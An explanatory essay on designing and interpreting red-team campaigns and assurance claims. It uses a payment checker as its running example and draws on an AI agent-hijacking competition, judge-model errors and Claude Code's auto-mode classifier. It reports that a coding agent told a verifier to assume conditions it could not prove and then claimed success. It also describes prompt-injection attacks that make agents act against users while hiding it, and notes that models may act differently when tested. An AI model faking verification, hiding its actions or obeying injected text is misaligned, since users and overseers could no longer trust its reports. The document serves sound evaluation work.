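The finance director is worried about an employee who has read the payment checker's code and has a reason to steal, so the company hires a red team. Before the team starts, the company defines a win as a payment list that the checker approves even though it sends more than £1,000 in one day to an unapproved account. The team should also report crashes and refusals of permitted lists, but these don't count as wins. Without an agreed definition, the red team and the checker's builders will argue about the result afterwards, because they want opposite outcomes.

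Defining a win takes more work when the rule isn't arithmetic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition in agent hijacking, run by the security company Gray Swan AI. The 464 participants tried to make AI agents act against their users across 41 scenarios and 13 models. For each scenario, the organisers named the harmful action in advance, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, a win also required that the agent's final reply give the user no sign of what it had done.

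The company then fixes the attackers' access, the hours and submissions they may use, and the point at which the campaign ends. Without a fixed end point, a manager could stop the campaign early and call it clean. The team should attack a copy of the checker so that no real money moves. The copy should include the software that turns an approved list into bank payments, because the payment checker's flaw lies in the difference between what the checker reads and what the bank pays.

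The choice of testers depends on whether the company wants breadth or depth. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, compares fifty testers who each spend an hour on many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. Both teams spend fifty hours in total, but the large team covers more kinds of attack and the experts find harder ones. For the payment checker, a programmer and someone from accounts who knows how invoices arrive in practice would probably notice different things.

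One participant can greatly affect a red team's result. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one participant, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against 9 models. Without that person, several models might have looked safer.

The team logs every attempt, including the failures, with the checker's version and its verdict. In the competition, participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them to the organisers for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The organisers needed a record of every attempt, not just the submissions, to calculate the lower rate.

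Someone outside the red team then checks each win against the specification and tries to reproduce it. If the checker is built on a language model, the report should give the number of repetitions and how many succeeded.

### Repairing and attacking again

Suppose a tester gets a list approved that pays one account under two names, "Harlow Ltd" and "Harlow Limited". A programmer who thinks the problem is abbreviations might make the checker treat "Ltd" and "Limited" as the same word. The checker would then refuse that list and many others like it, but "Harlow" and "Harlow & Sons" would still produce two totals for the same account.

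Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, describe this danger for software in general. They avoid talking about "the fault" behind a failure, because two programmers who see the same failure may make different changes that fix the program for different sets of inputs. They call each such set a failure region. A programmer guided too closely by the failed test may fix only the part of the region that the test came from.

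The company eventually makes the checker total payments by account number, which removes the whole region. Rerunning the winning list can't distinguish this repair from the narrow one, because both versions reject it. The original tester is well suited to look for close variants. But the company also needs new campaigns by people who haven't heard about the earlier win, because someone who knows where the last flaw was will probably start there.

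### How much to tell the attackers

The company could give the red team only the rule and a way to submit lists, or it could share the code as well. The best-known argument for sharing the code is Kerckhoffs's principle, the assumption that an attacker knows everything except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs published it in 1883 among his requirements for military ciphers. An army has to teach its cipher system to many people and can't replace the system quickly if the enemy captures one of them, but it can change a key overnight.

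A similar argument applies to checkers. Former employees and the supplier's staff may know the code, and the company can't make them forget it. A red team also has only days, while a thief may have years, so giving the team the code saves it from spending its time on what a patient thief would eventually work out. If skilled testers with the code find nothing, equally skilled testers without it would probably have found nothing either, but testers with the code might find flaws that testers without it missed.

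The company still has good reasons to run other campaigns in which the attackers can't see the code. If attackers who know everything about a checker defeat every version of it, as they did with the image detectors of 2017, their wins can't show whether the latest version is better than the one before. The company also has to decide what to repair first, and a flaw that any clerk could find in an afternoon is more urgent than one that only five trusted programmers could find. And people who have read the code may adopt its builders' view of the problem, while someone who has only seen the payment form might try something the builders never considered.

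### Wins that the scorer got wrong

When the target is a language model, testers can't calculate whether an attack succeeded, so they often use another model, called a judge, to score it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared such judges with people. The researchers ran five attack methods against four language models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, and used one judge to flag harmful answers. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers and considered 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, so the judge had recorded more than three false successes for every real one. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.) The labellers' standard was not strict, since they counted an answer as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked.

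The 22% depends on how the attacks work, so it isn't a general rate for that judge. One method made up to 10,000 tries per request, and each try is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000 would have a 99.995% chance of flagging at least one in 10,000, and so of recording a successful attack on a perfectly safe model. In one of the paper's comparisons, the method with the most tries had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers allowed for the judge's false positives.

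*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled answers, half harmful and half harmless. The judges often did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy varied with the model under attack. When the researchers simply asked for something harmful, one judge classified 45% of one model's answers correctly and 58% of another's.

The original judge had already marked every answer in this experiment as harmful. Obvious refusals, which are easy to score and make up most of what an attack produces, were missing, so the judges would presumably do much better on a complete log. The study also can't show how many successful attacks the original judge missed, because nobody labelled the answers it hadn't flagged. Still, when successful attacks are rare, the measured success rate depends on how the difficult answers are scored. Using several judges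 did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong label.

The hijacking competition relied less on a judge's opinion. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, an ordinary program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model scored the agent's final reply in most scenarios, but it didn't see the attacker's text, so that text couldn't influence it directly.

### What one confirmed miss establishes

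A single confirmed miss disproves the claim that a checker never misses. It doesn't show how often the checker will miss forbidden lists in ordinary use, because the red team was searching for a miss.

Frankl and colleagues analyse the difference by comparing two ways of testing. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from ordinary use and waits for failures. In debug testing, the tester hunts for them. Suppose a program has one failure region. Let q be the chance that one input from ordinary use falls in it, and d the chance that one of the hunter's tests does. If the programmers remove the region as soon as a test hits it, the expected failure rate in ordinary use after T tests is

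- after operational testing: q × (1 − q)ᵀ
- after debug testing: q × (1 − d)ᵀ

Hunting is better if d is greater than q. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary forbidden lists hits a flaw in the payment checker, and 1 in 20 of a red-teamer's lists does. After 100 lists, the chance of having missed the flaw is 90% with ordinary lists and 0.6% with the red-teamer's. If each of the red-teamer's lists costs ten times as much to write, the same money buys only ten of them. The chance of missing the flaw is then 60%, which is still lower than the 90% with ordinary lists.

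When a checker has more than one flaw, hunting for failures can leave it less reliable than testing it on ordinary lists would. Suppose flaw A affects 1 in 200 ordinary forbidden lists but the red team never thinks of it, while flaw B affects one in a million and the team finds it within an hour. Fixing B lowers the miss rate in ordinary use only from 0.5001% to 0.5%. A test on 300 ordinary forbidden lists would have had a 78% chance of exposing A. Frankl and colleagues warn that a method that is good at finding failures may in this way deliver a less reliable program.

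They measure a flaw's importance only by how often it causes failures in ordinary use, not by its consequences. That is reasonable for typing errors, but the frequency can be irrelevant when thieves are involved, because a thief who learns of flaw B can use it every day. The company should therefore repair both flaws, and it can't estimate the damage from B from past traffic.

Frankl and colleagues think that when failures in use are extremely rare, deliberately searching for failures is the only kind of testing with some hope of making a program more reliable. But even if the search succeeds, the tester can't demonstrate how reliable the program has become.

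### Comparing attack success rates

Red teams often report an attack success rate, which readers use to rank systems or attack methods. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these rankings are unsound. They argue that a comparison is meaningful only if the two rates estimate the same kind of quantity and the scoring measures that quantity accurately in both cases.

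One of their examples is a published comparison between two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The weaker-looking method had one answer per request in which to succeed. The other had 392, and the researchers counted a success if the answer that a scoring model rated highest was harmful. If a single answer is harmful 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

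1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%

The difference between 89% and 31% could therefore come entirely from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by its two-year survival rate and another by its three-year rate. They also gave an older language model 160 unaltered requests, 50 times each, with its answers set to vary a great deal. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. The best attack method in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a different judge.

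The choice of requests can also spoil a comparison. That earlier study included ten supposedly harmful requests about politics. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

Their condition on scoring concerns the judge's errors. If α is the true success rate, a judge will on average report

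(share of real wins it recognises) × α + (share of failures it counts as wins) × (1 − α)

Suppose attackers succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. For the first system, the judge labels 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%. The second system looks worse although the two are equally safe. To rule this out, people would have to check samples of the judge's verdicts separately for each system.

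The hijacking competition used the same scenarios and scoring for most of its models, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. This makes its comparison better than most, even though Anthropic, which proposed the competition, also made the models that did best. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant.

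But those rates are per attempt. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The main results leave out four scenarios from an opening round. For a company that expects one attacker to keep trying, the number of scenarios beaten is more informative than the 0.5% rate.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually know less. However, the rates also average over beginners and failed experiments, which lowers them. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again. An attacker who already has a working attack therefore succeeds far more often than participants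 did against the Claude models, where 0.5% to 1.3% of attempts worked.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times. That success rate of about 3.4% is close to the later competition's 3.2%, but the tasks and models were different, so the similarity isn't evidence that agents have stayed equally vulnerable. Participants in the earlier competition also got every model to break every rule they targeted, so a reader could equally well describe the result as 100%.

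### When the red team finds nothing

Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, complain that testers often infer future reliability from a series of results in an arbitrary way. In a red-team campaign, testers choose each list after seeing what happened to the one before, so the lists are neither independent nor a sample from any stated population. A campaign without a win therefore can't be treated as a very large blind test. If five testers each submit 200 lists to the repaired payment checker without a win, the rule of three does not justify the 0.3% bound on the miss rate that it would give for a thousand clean lists in a blind test.

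Each campaign is one trial, and Kaur counts a second trial only if it starts from the beginning, with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. The company has therefore run at most five trials. For five clean trials, the upper bound on the chance that one more campaign of the same kind would find a miss is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

To find out what a clean campaign says about the checker itself, Kaur uses two rates:

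- q₁ is the chance that a campaign succeeds against a bad checker.
- q₀ is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one.

A clean campaign multiplies the odds that the checker is bad by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

In Kaur's example, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%. The ratio is 0.1/0.9, so one clean campaign divides the odds that the checker is bad by nine. Someone who had put the chance of a bad checker at 50% would now put it at 10%. Kaur expresses this in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds, so the campaign provides about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9). If the harm rates being compared were 0.1% and 0.05%, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much.

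The table gives other combinations. Kaur chose the rates for illustration, not from measurements of any real red team.

| Success against a bad checker (q₁) | Success against an acceptable one (q₀) | Clean campaigns | Odds of a bad checker divided by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 10% | 5 | 59,049 | 15.85 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 | 2.92 |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 1 | 0 |

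If a red team beats nearly everything, its failure to beat a checker is little evidence that the checker is good, because it is almost as unlikely to fail against a good checker as against a bad one. For the payment checker, q₀, the probability of a recorded win against an acceptable checker, is zero, since nobody can find a miss in a program that adds up correctly. For a language model, q₀ may be high, because even an acceptable model can be beaten occasionally and a judge that records false wins raises q₀ further.

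To estimate q₁, testers need a model they know to be bad. Kaur reports that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which would make the measured q₁ too high for the model the laboratory wants to assess. Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

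### Five clean campaigns against the payment checker

The company can measure q₁ with a planted fault. Before the five campaigns, it gave ten other testers a copy of the repaired checker, altered to treat an account number with spaces and the same number without them as two accounts. Each tester had the code and one day. Eight of them found a forbidden list that the copy approved.

The testers shouldn't know whether they have a faulty copy or the real checker. People search harder when they are sure there is something to find, so a detection rate measured on testers who know about the fault would be too high.

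The observed detection rate is 80%. If the real checker had a fault that was just as easy to find, the chance that five separate campaigns would all miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

But ten campaigns are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. The lower 95% limit is 49.3%, the rate at which eight or more successes in ten would have a 5% chance. At that rate, the chance of five clean campaigns is 0.507⁵, or about 3.3%. If we instead treat all detection rates as equally likely before the ten campaigns, update on their results, and average over the remaining uncertainty, the chance of five clean campaigns is 0.5%.

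If the finance director had thought there was an even chance that such a fault remained, she should now put the chance at about 3% or less. This is a useful result for five days' work, but it assumes that the five campaigns are independent and that the real fault is no harder to find than the planted one.

The testers may all have trained at the same firm, or use the same software to generate lists. Suppose they share a checklist that covers 80% of the faults a checker might have, and they find every fault on it and no others. Each campaign then has an 80% chance of finding a randomly chosen fault, but the chance that all five miss it is 20%, rather than the 0.03% expected if the campaigns were independent. Even moderate differences in how easily faults are found raise this chance. If each campaign has a 98% chance of finding a fault in one half of the faults and a 62% chance in the other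 half, the average is still 80%, but the chance that all five miss a randomly chosen fault is 0.4%, about twelve times as high as under independence.

Ten campaigns against one planted fault can't reveal this problem, because they show only how much testers' results vary on that fault. The company would learn more by planting several different faults and seeing whether testers always miss the same ones.

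A real fault is also likely to be harder to find than a planted one, for the same reasons as with the blind test set. The first red team has also already had a chance to find the easy ones. If each campaign had only a 10% chance of finding a remaining fault, all five would miss it 59% of the time, and a clean result would be very weak evidence that no faults remain. The five campaigns are good evidence only against faults that such testers would find at least 45% of the time.

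### When to stop looking

A slowdown in the attackers' successes might show that they have found nearly everything. For each model in the hijacking competition, Dziemian and colleagues plotted successes against attempts. The curves are roughly straight, so an attempt late in the competition was about as likely to succeed as one near the start.

The curves count successful attacks rather than distinct flaws, so they don't show that the models had an endless supply of flaws. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant who had found an attack that worked could change a few words and score again. Several curves steepen between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, participants had found effective attacks and were reusing them. A straight line could come from one flaw used repeatedly or from hundreds of flaws used once each.

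The curves do show that a small budget can mislead. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, a team that stopped after 200 independent attempts would have a 37% chance of finding nothing. With 12,000 attempts, participants easily beat the same model. CAISI helped analyse the results, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions because models are getting better at resisting known attacks, which makes fixed tests less informative.

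The systems tested were agents, not safety checkers, and the organisers asked for the separate filters that some companies put around their models to be switched off. The curves therefore don't show how many attacks a checker would have stopped.

A red team that wants to know when to stop should count distinct flaws. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the share of finds that occurred exactly once as the chance that the next find will be new. Suppose ten separate campaigns against a checker each report one flaw. Six report the same flaw, two report another, and the remaining two each report a flaw that no other campaign found. Two of the ten finds are unique, so the next campaign's find has about a 20% chance of being new. If the campaigns share methods, the estimate covers only flaws those methods can reach. Deciding what counts as the same flaw also takes judgement, for the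 reasons Frankl and colleagues give.

For the payment checker, the company might stop after five clean campaigns in a row and restart the count after every repair. Each new round gives a faulty version another chance to pass by luck, so the company should also record how many rounds it took.

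## Stating which cases and which attackers a result covers

The original version of the company's payment checker refused 300 forbidden lists and then approved one that a red-teamer wrote. After the repair, five campaigns found nothing. The finance director has to describe these results to an auditor who wasn't there. She can make three kinds of claim, and she will mislead the auditor if she uses evidence for one kind to support another.

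### Three kinds of claim

A rate claim states how often a checker errs on a named population. For example, the original checker misses fewer than 0.99% of the forbidden lists that these writers produce from the rule, with 95% confidence. One more miss wouldn't refute this, because the claim allows some misses. The population can be very narrow. All 4,278 altered Scratch rewrites that CertiBlock's checker refused had an undeclared extra edit, and BioFirewall's 288 gene-editing plans came from only three templates.

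A resistance claim is about particular attackers and what they failed to do. Five testers, who each had the code and one day, found no forbidden list that the repaired checker approved. This result doesn't give an error rate over cases, because the testers chose which cases to try. If one tester had found such a list, that would have refuted the claim that attackers with this access, skill and time can't find one, and the same claim about attackers with more access, skill or time.

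A universal claim covers every input, under listed assumptions. One example is the claim that the repaired checker never approves a list that sends more than £1,000 to an unapproved account, provided that the bank pays the account numbers in the file. A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, but establishing one requires either a proof or passing tests on every possible input.

A proof covers only what somebody wrote down to be proved, so universal claims are easy to misread. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI coding agents wrote security software, and a tool called GNATprove verified 49,280 conditions about it. One of the programs implements FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers. When encoding a message, the program packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest size of FrodoKEM but wrong for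 the larger ones. GNATprove accepted every condition, and the program passed the official test examples for the smallest size. Only the examples for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The agent wrote both the specification and the program, so its misreading of the standard went into both. The proof was also narrower than the word "verified" suggests. For FrodoKEM, it ruled out run-time errors, such as reading outside the program's memory, but didn't show that the program computed the right answer.

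A correct proof of the same kind could have shown that the original payment checker never approves any list that sends more than £1,000 to unapproved accounts under one typed name. The proof would cover every possible list, but a thief could still take £50,000 a day by using many different names.

The assumptions need as much attention as the proof. Philipp lists several, including that the compiler translates the program correctly and that the parts GNATprove doesn't examine, such as the source of random numbers, behave as described. Someone other than the program's author should read such a list. In another of the programs, a human reviewer noticed that when the agent couldn't prove some of the conditions, it had told GNATprove to assume them and reported success.

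### Carrying a bound to other cases

The finance director cares about the lists her staff will submit, which may differ from the ones the writers made up. As before, D is the population of forbidden lists in the test and M is the miss set. Let U be the population of forbidden lists in actual use. Suppose that no list is more than B times as frequent in U as in D. Adding up the frequencies of all the lists in M then gives

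U(M) ≤ B × D(M)

So the company can multiply its bound by B. If B is 5, the 0.99% becomes about 5%.

Sometimes B is easy to work out. The writers produced equal numbers of lists for each of the rule's three clauses. If the forbidden lists in actual use all broke the same clause, lists of that kind would be three times as frequent as in the test, and B would be 3. No other mix of the three clauses gives a higher B, so the bound is at most 2.98% for any mix, provided that the lists within each clause resemble the writers' lists.

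That condition is hard to meet. Lists with one account under two names made up 1 in 1,000 of the writers' cases. If they make up 1 in 10 of the forbidden lists in actual use, B is at least 100 and the bound rises to 99%, which is too high to be useful. If a kind of list occurs in use but the writers would never produce it, no finite B exists. Kaur makes the same point about AI models in general, noting that a model could fail only on inputs that the test almost never samples but users submit almost all the time. A test with no failures therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless the testers add an assumption that links the test cases to the cases in use.

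Attackers call for a different calculation, because they look for the region where the checker fails. If a share w of forbidden cases comes from attackers who always succeed, and the rest resemble the test cases, the overall bound is

w + (1 − w) × 0.99%

With w at 20%, the overall bound is 20.8%, nearly all of it from the attackers. Even with w at 1%, the bound doubles from 0.99% to 1.98%. If the remaining cases also differ from the test cases, the company has to multiply the 0.99% by B. With B at 5 and w at 20%, the overall bound is about 24%.

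The company can't get B or w from the blind test. B compares two populations, and the test contains cases from only one of them. A sample of real forbidden lists would help, but the company would have to find the ones that the checker approved. Even then, the sample could miss rare lists, and B is a maximum over all lists. So the company has to argue for a value of B from what it knows about how lists are created. For example, if staff can enter payments only through a form that allows at most 50 lines, the company can ignore longer lists.

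The value of w depends on whether somebody decides to steal. Past fraud gives only a minimum for w, because the company knows only about the thefts it has detected. The value can also change overnight if an employee who knows about a flaw loses his job or tells a friend.

Some researchers measure how similar test cases are to real ones. This doesn't yield B, but it is informative. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical, the requests had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other but only about 0.06 to the real messages. This shows that the test sets don't represent ordinary use, though their designers never meant them to. We don't know how well they represent real attacks because, as far as Kaur knows, no large public collection of real attacks exists. Two populations can also be similar on average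 even though one contains a kind of case that the other lacks.

### One checker, several populations

Anthropic has published results for the same checker on several populations. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands on the user's computer and originally asked the user for permission before running them. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model approves or blocks the commands instead. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. The first three rows of the table come from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the rest come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

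| Cases | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Claude Code for Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers in a study | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted into coding sessions | Not given | 7% missed after repairs |
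| Hijacking attempts by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator | 720 per model | None succeeded |

No single number could replace this table, because pooling the 52 real actions with the 1,000 artificial ones would give a miss rate of about 6%, which mostly reflects the artificial ones. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most relevant for readers worried about an agent that does too much.

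The 17% miss rate is still uncertain. If it means nine misses in 52, the 95% upper bound is about 28%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they include no dangerous actions that everybody overlooked. Anthropic also used this set to tune the classifier's fast first stage, so the test wasn't blind. The reported miss rate for the first stage alone is 6.6%, which can't come from a single count out of 52, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Perhaps it is an average over repeated runs, but the counts weren't published.

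In the study with paid testers, each of 1,053 people saw one dangerous command among ordinary ones. The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 937. The comparison is fair in that both judged the same commands. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands there were, so readers can't tell how many independent tests the 1,053 amount to.

Apollo's result combines attacks Anthropic used for the repairs with attacks Anthropic never saw. On the unseen attacks, the repaired classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. If its miss rate on the unseen attacks before the repairs was 12%, the same as its overall rate, it would now miss about 7.8% of them. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

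The zero in the last row is good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but it is little evidence about the classifier, because the attacks hardly ever worked without auto mode either. Without it, they succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average, which would be two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. The zero comes from 72 scenarios run ten times each, so the upper bound on the success rate is 0.42% if all 720 attempts count as independent and 4.1% if only the scenarios do. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, so this wasn't an adaptive attack on the models it tested.

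Anthropic also reports that, among sessions a safety system had already flagged, 2.4% of auto-mode sessions contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of sessions where users approved actions themselves. Neither figure is a rate for all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

None of Anthropic's miss rates covers actions that skip the classifier, such as edits to files inside the user's project. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an outside test with 128 ambiguous scenarios found a miss rate of 81%, and many of the risky actions were file edits of this kind. This account is second-hand, and the scenarios were chosen to be difficult, so the 81% isn't a rate for ordinary use. It is compatible with Anthropic's figures because it comes from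 a different set of cases and includes actions that never reach the classifier.

### How Common Criteria grades attackers

Stating which attackers a result covers requires a way to describe them. Security engineers can use the one in Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and network equipment. The latest edition of its evaluation requirements is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

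Common Criteria puts tests and vulnerability assessment in separate classes. In the functional tests, the developer and evaluator check that the product's security features work as specified. In the vulnerability analysis, the evaluator looks for ways around those features and tries them. A product needs a separate verdict on each, so good functional test results can't make up for a successful attack.

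*Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, lists what the evaluator receives at each of five levels of vulnerability analysis.

| Level | Attacker the product must resist | What the evaluator has besides the product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | The product's security claims, its user guidance and public information about possible weaknesses |
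| 2 | Basic | Also the functional specification, design and security architecture |
| 3 | Enhanced-basic | Also part of the implementation, such as source code, and the results of functional tests |
| 4 | Moderate | Also the rest of the implementation |
| 5 | High | The same as at level 4 |

Evaluators grade an attack by adding up points for what it requires. In the version from PSA Certified (2024), a certification scheme for connected devices, the points cover the time the attack takes and the attacker's expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it. Common Criteria calls access the "window of opportunity". On ETSI's scale, a product gets no rating if any attack scoring nine points or fewer works. It resists basic attackers if every working attack scores at least 10 points, and attackers with high potential only if every one scores more than 24.

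Example values from car security in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) show how unstable such a grade can be. Suppose the first person to break a chip is an expert (6 points) who needs up to six months (17) and specialised equipment (4). If the other two factors add nothing, the total is 27, in the band for the least feasible attacks. The expert then publishes the method. A merely proficient attacker (3) can now repeat it on the unchanged chip within a month (4) with the same equipment (4), for a total of 11, in the band for the most feasible attacks. The paper notes that the points for time and expertise depend on what experts know on the day of the rating. ETSI warns that a product may start out resistant to attackers with high potential and end up resistant only to basic ones.

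People who evaluate AI checkers could borrow the separate verdicts, the practice of choosing the grade of attacker before the work starts, and the rule that evaluators see more of the product when they stand in for stronger attackers. A conclusion such as "resists attackers of this grade, as of this date" is more useful than an attack success rate reported without a description of the attackers.

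The points themselves would transfer badly to AI systems. Equipment matters a great deal when the attacker has to open a chip, but someone attacking a language model often needs only a keyboard. Many successful attacks on AI agents would score close to zero, so the scores couldn't be used to distinguish a fairly resistant agent from one with almost no resistance. The scale also has no separate factor for the number of tries, which can matter more than expertise.

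Common Criteria also assumes that a test ends in a clear pass or fail, but a language model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. An evaluator can search a product's source code for the line that causes a weakness, whereas a network's weights don't reveal its design in that way. A certificate also applies to one version of a product, and AI companies can replace a model within months.

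The payment checker fits Common Criteria much better than a language model does. It always gives the same verdict on the same list, and an evaluator can read all its code.

### A short reporting form

Kaur proposes a 22-line template for reporting a red-team result with no failures. The template covers the trial unit, the exact counts, the bound, and the rates at which the red team succeeds against bad and acceptable models. Few developers publish this much. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI models, she found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact total.

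A shorter form is enough for the payment checker, with extra lines for its version, the date and what the writers knew. After the repair, the custodian reran the 300 lists on the new version.

| | Original version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Checker and date | Totals by typed name; digest on file; March 2026 | Totals by account number; digest on file; May 2026 |
| **Blind test** | | |
| Source of cases | 300 forbidden lists, 100 per clause | The same 300 lists, still sealed |
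| What the writers knew | The rule only | The rule only |
| Trial unit | One list | One list |
| Misses | 0 in 300 | 0 in 300 |
| Bound (95%) | 0.99% of such lists, if independent | 0.99% of such lists, if independent |
| **Red team** | | |
| Attackers' access | Code, verdicts and a copy of the payment software | The same |
| Effort | One team with a limit of five days | Five separate testers, one day and 200 lists each |
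| Trial unit | One campaign | One campaign |
| Wins | 1 in 1: one account under two names | 0 in 5 |
| Bound (95%) | Not needed, since the checker has a confirmed miss | 45% for the chance that another such campaign would win |
| Planted fault | None | 8 of 10 similar testers found it |
| **Exclusions** | False alarms; payments filed under the wrong day | The same, and faults harder to find than the planted one |

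The blind-test lines are the same in both columns, apart from the note that the set is still sealed. An auditor who saw only those lines couldn't tell which checker let an employee take £50,000 a day.

The 0.99% bounds the share of lists that the checker misses, while the 45% bounds the chance that another day's search would find a miss. The company therefore shouldn't directly compare, average or multiply them. The planted-fault line belongs next to the five clean campaigns because it shows that such testers can find at least one kind of fault.

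Kaur wants developers to report both the exact bound calculated from the raw count and a bound that allows for similar cases. Similarity between cases can raise the bound, to as much as 9.5% for 30 scenarios with ten variants each.

The exclusions line is the easiest to leave blank. For harms so rare that no affordable test could find them, Kaur recommends stating that a clean result isn't enough to certify the system and naming the other evidence the developer relies on.

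### What lapses when the checker changes

After the company repaired the checker, the 0.99% bound no longer applied, because the new version misses a different set of lists. The custodian could restore the bound by rerunning the 300 sealed lists only because the builders had never seen them and none had guided the repair, unlike the red team's winning list.

The red team's win still applies to the original version, so any other company that still uses that version should treat it as broken. For the repaired version, the winning list is a useful regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't come back.

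The results of the five clean campaigns will stop applying when the code next changes. The testers' 80% detection rate may hold for longer because it describes their skill, but if the program grows from 200 lines to 20,000, they will probably find less in a day. A machine-checked proof also stops applying when the code changes, though rerunning it may take only minutes. The labels in the blind set stay correct as long as the rule stays the same. If the limit falls to £800, someone has to check every permitted list in the set again.

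A result can stop holding even if the checker doesn't change. If the bank starts to ignore spaces in account numbers, two strings that used to refer to different accounts may now refer to the same one. If someone publishes a new method of attack, earlier red-teaming campaigns no longer represent what attackers can do. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test can rule out an adversary who leaves a system's behaviour unchanged until approval and interferes afterwards. The proof applies when the adversary can see the approval and keeps its access, and nobody can revoke the approval.

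The company adds suppliers to its approved list every week and can't repeat all its tests each time. It can decide in advance which changes leave the results valid, and write down why. Adding an account to the list changes which payments the rule forbids, but not how the program adds them up. Changing how the program reads account numbers could invalidate the results, even if the edit is a single character.

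### Three overclaims and their corrections

Suppose the company has also commissioned a proof of the repaired program. The supplier, which is keen to sell, drafts three sentences for the auditor, and the finance director rewrites them.

| Overclaim | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| "The checker stops more than 99% of forbidden payments." | "The repaired checker refused all 300 forbidden lists that people wrote from the rule alone. If the lists are independent, its miss rate on such lists is below 0.99%, with 95% confidence. We have not measured its miss rate on real payments." |
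| "Experts tried to break the checker and failed." | "Experts with the code beat the original version. After the repair, five testers with the code and one day each found no miss. Eight of ten similar testers found a fault that we had planted in a copy." |
| "Mathematics guarantees that the checker is safe." | "A proof shows that the repaired program never approves a list that sends more than £1,000 to an unapproved account number. It assumes that the compiler works, the approved list is correct and the bank pays the account numbers in the file." |

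The accurate versions are longer, and the supplier will want to cut them. If there is room for only a few words about the blind test, "no misses in 300 lists written from the rule" is better than "a miss rate below 1%", because it includes where the lists came from and readers can still calculate the bound from the count.
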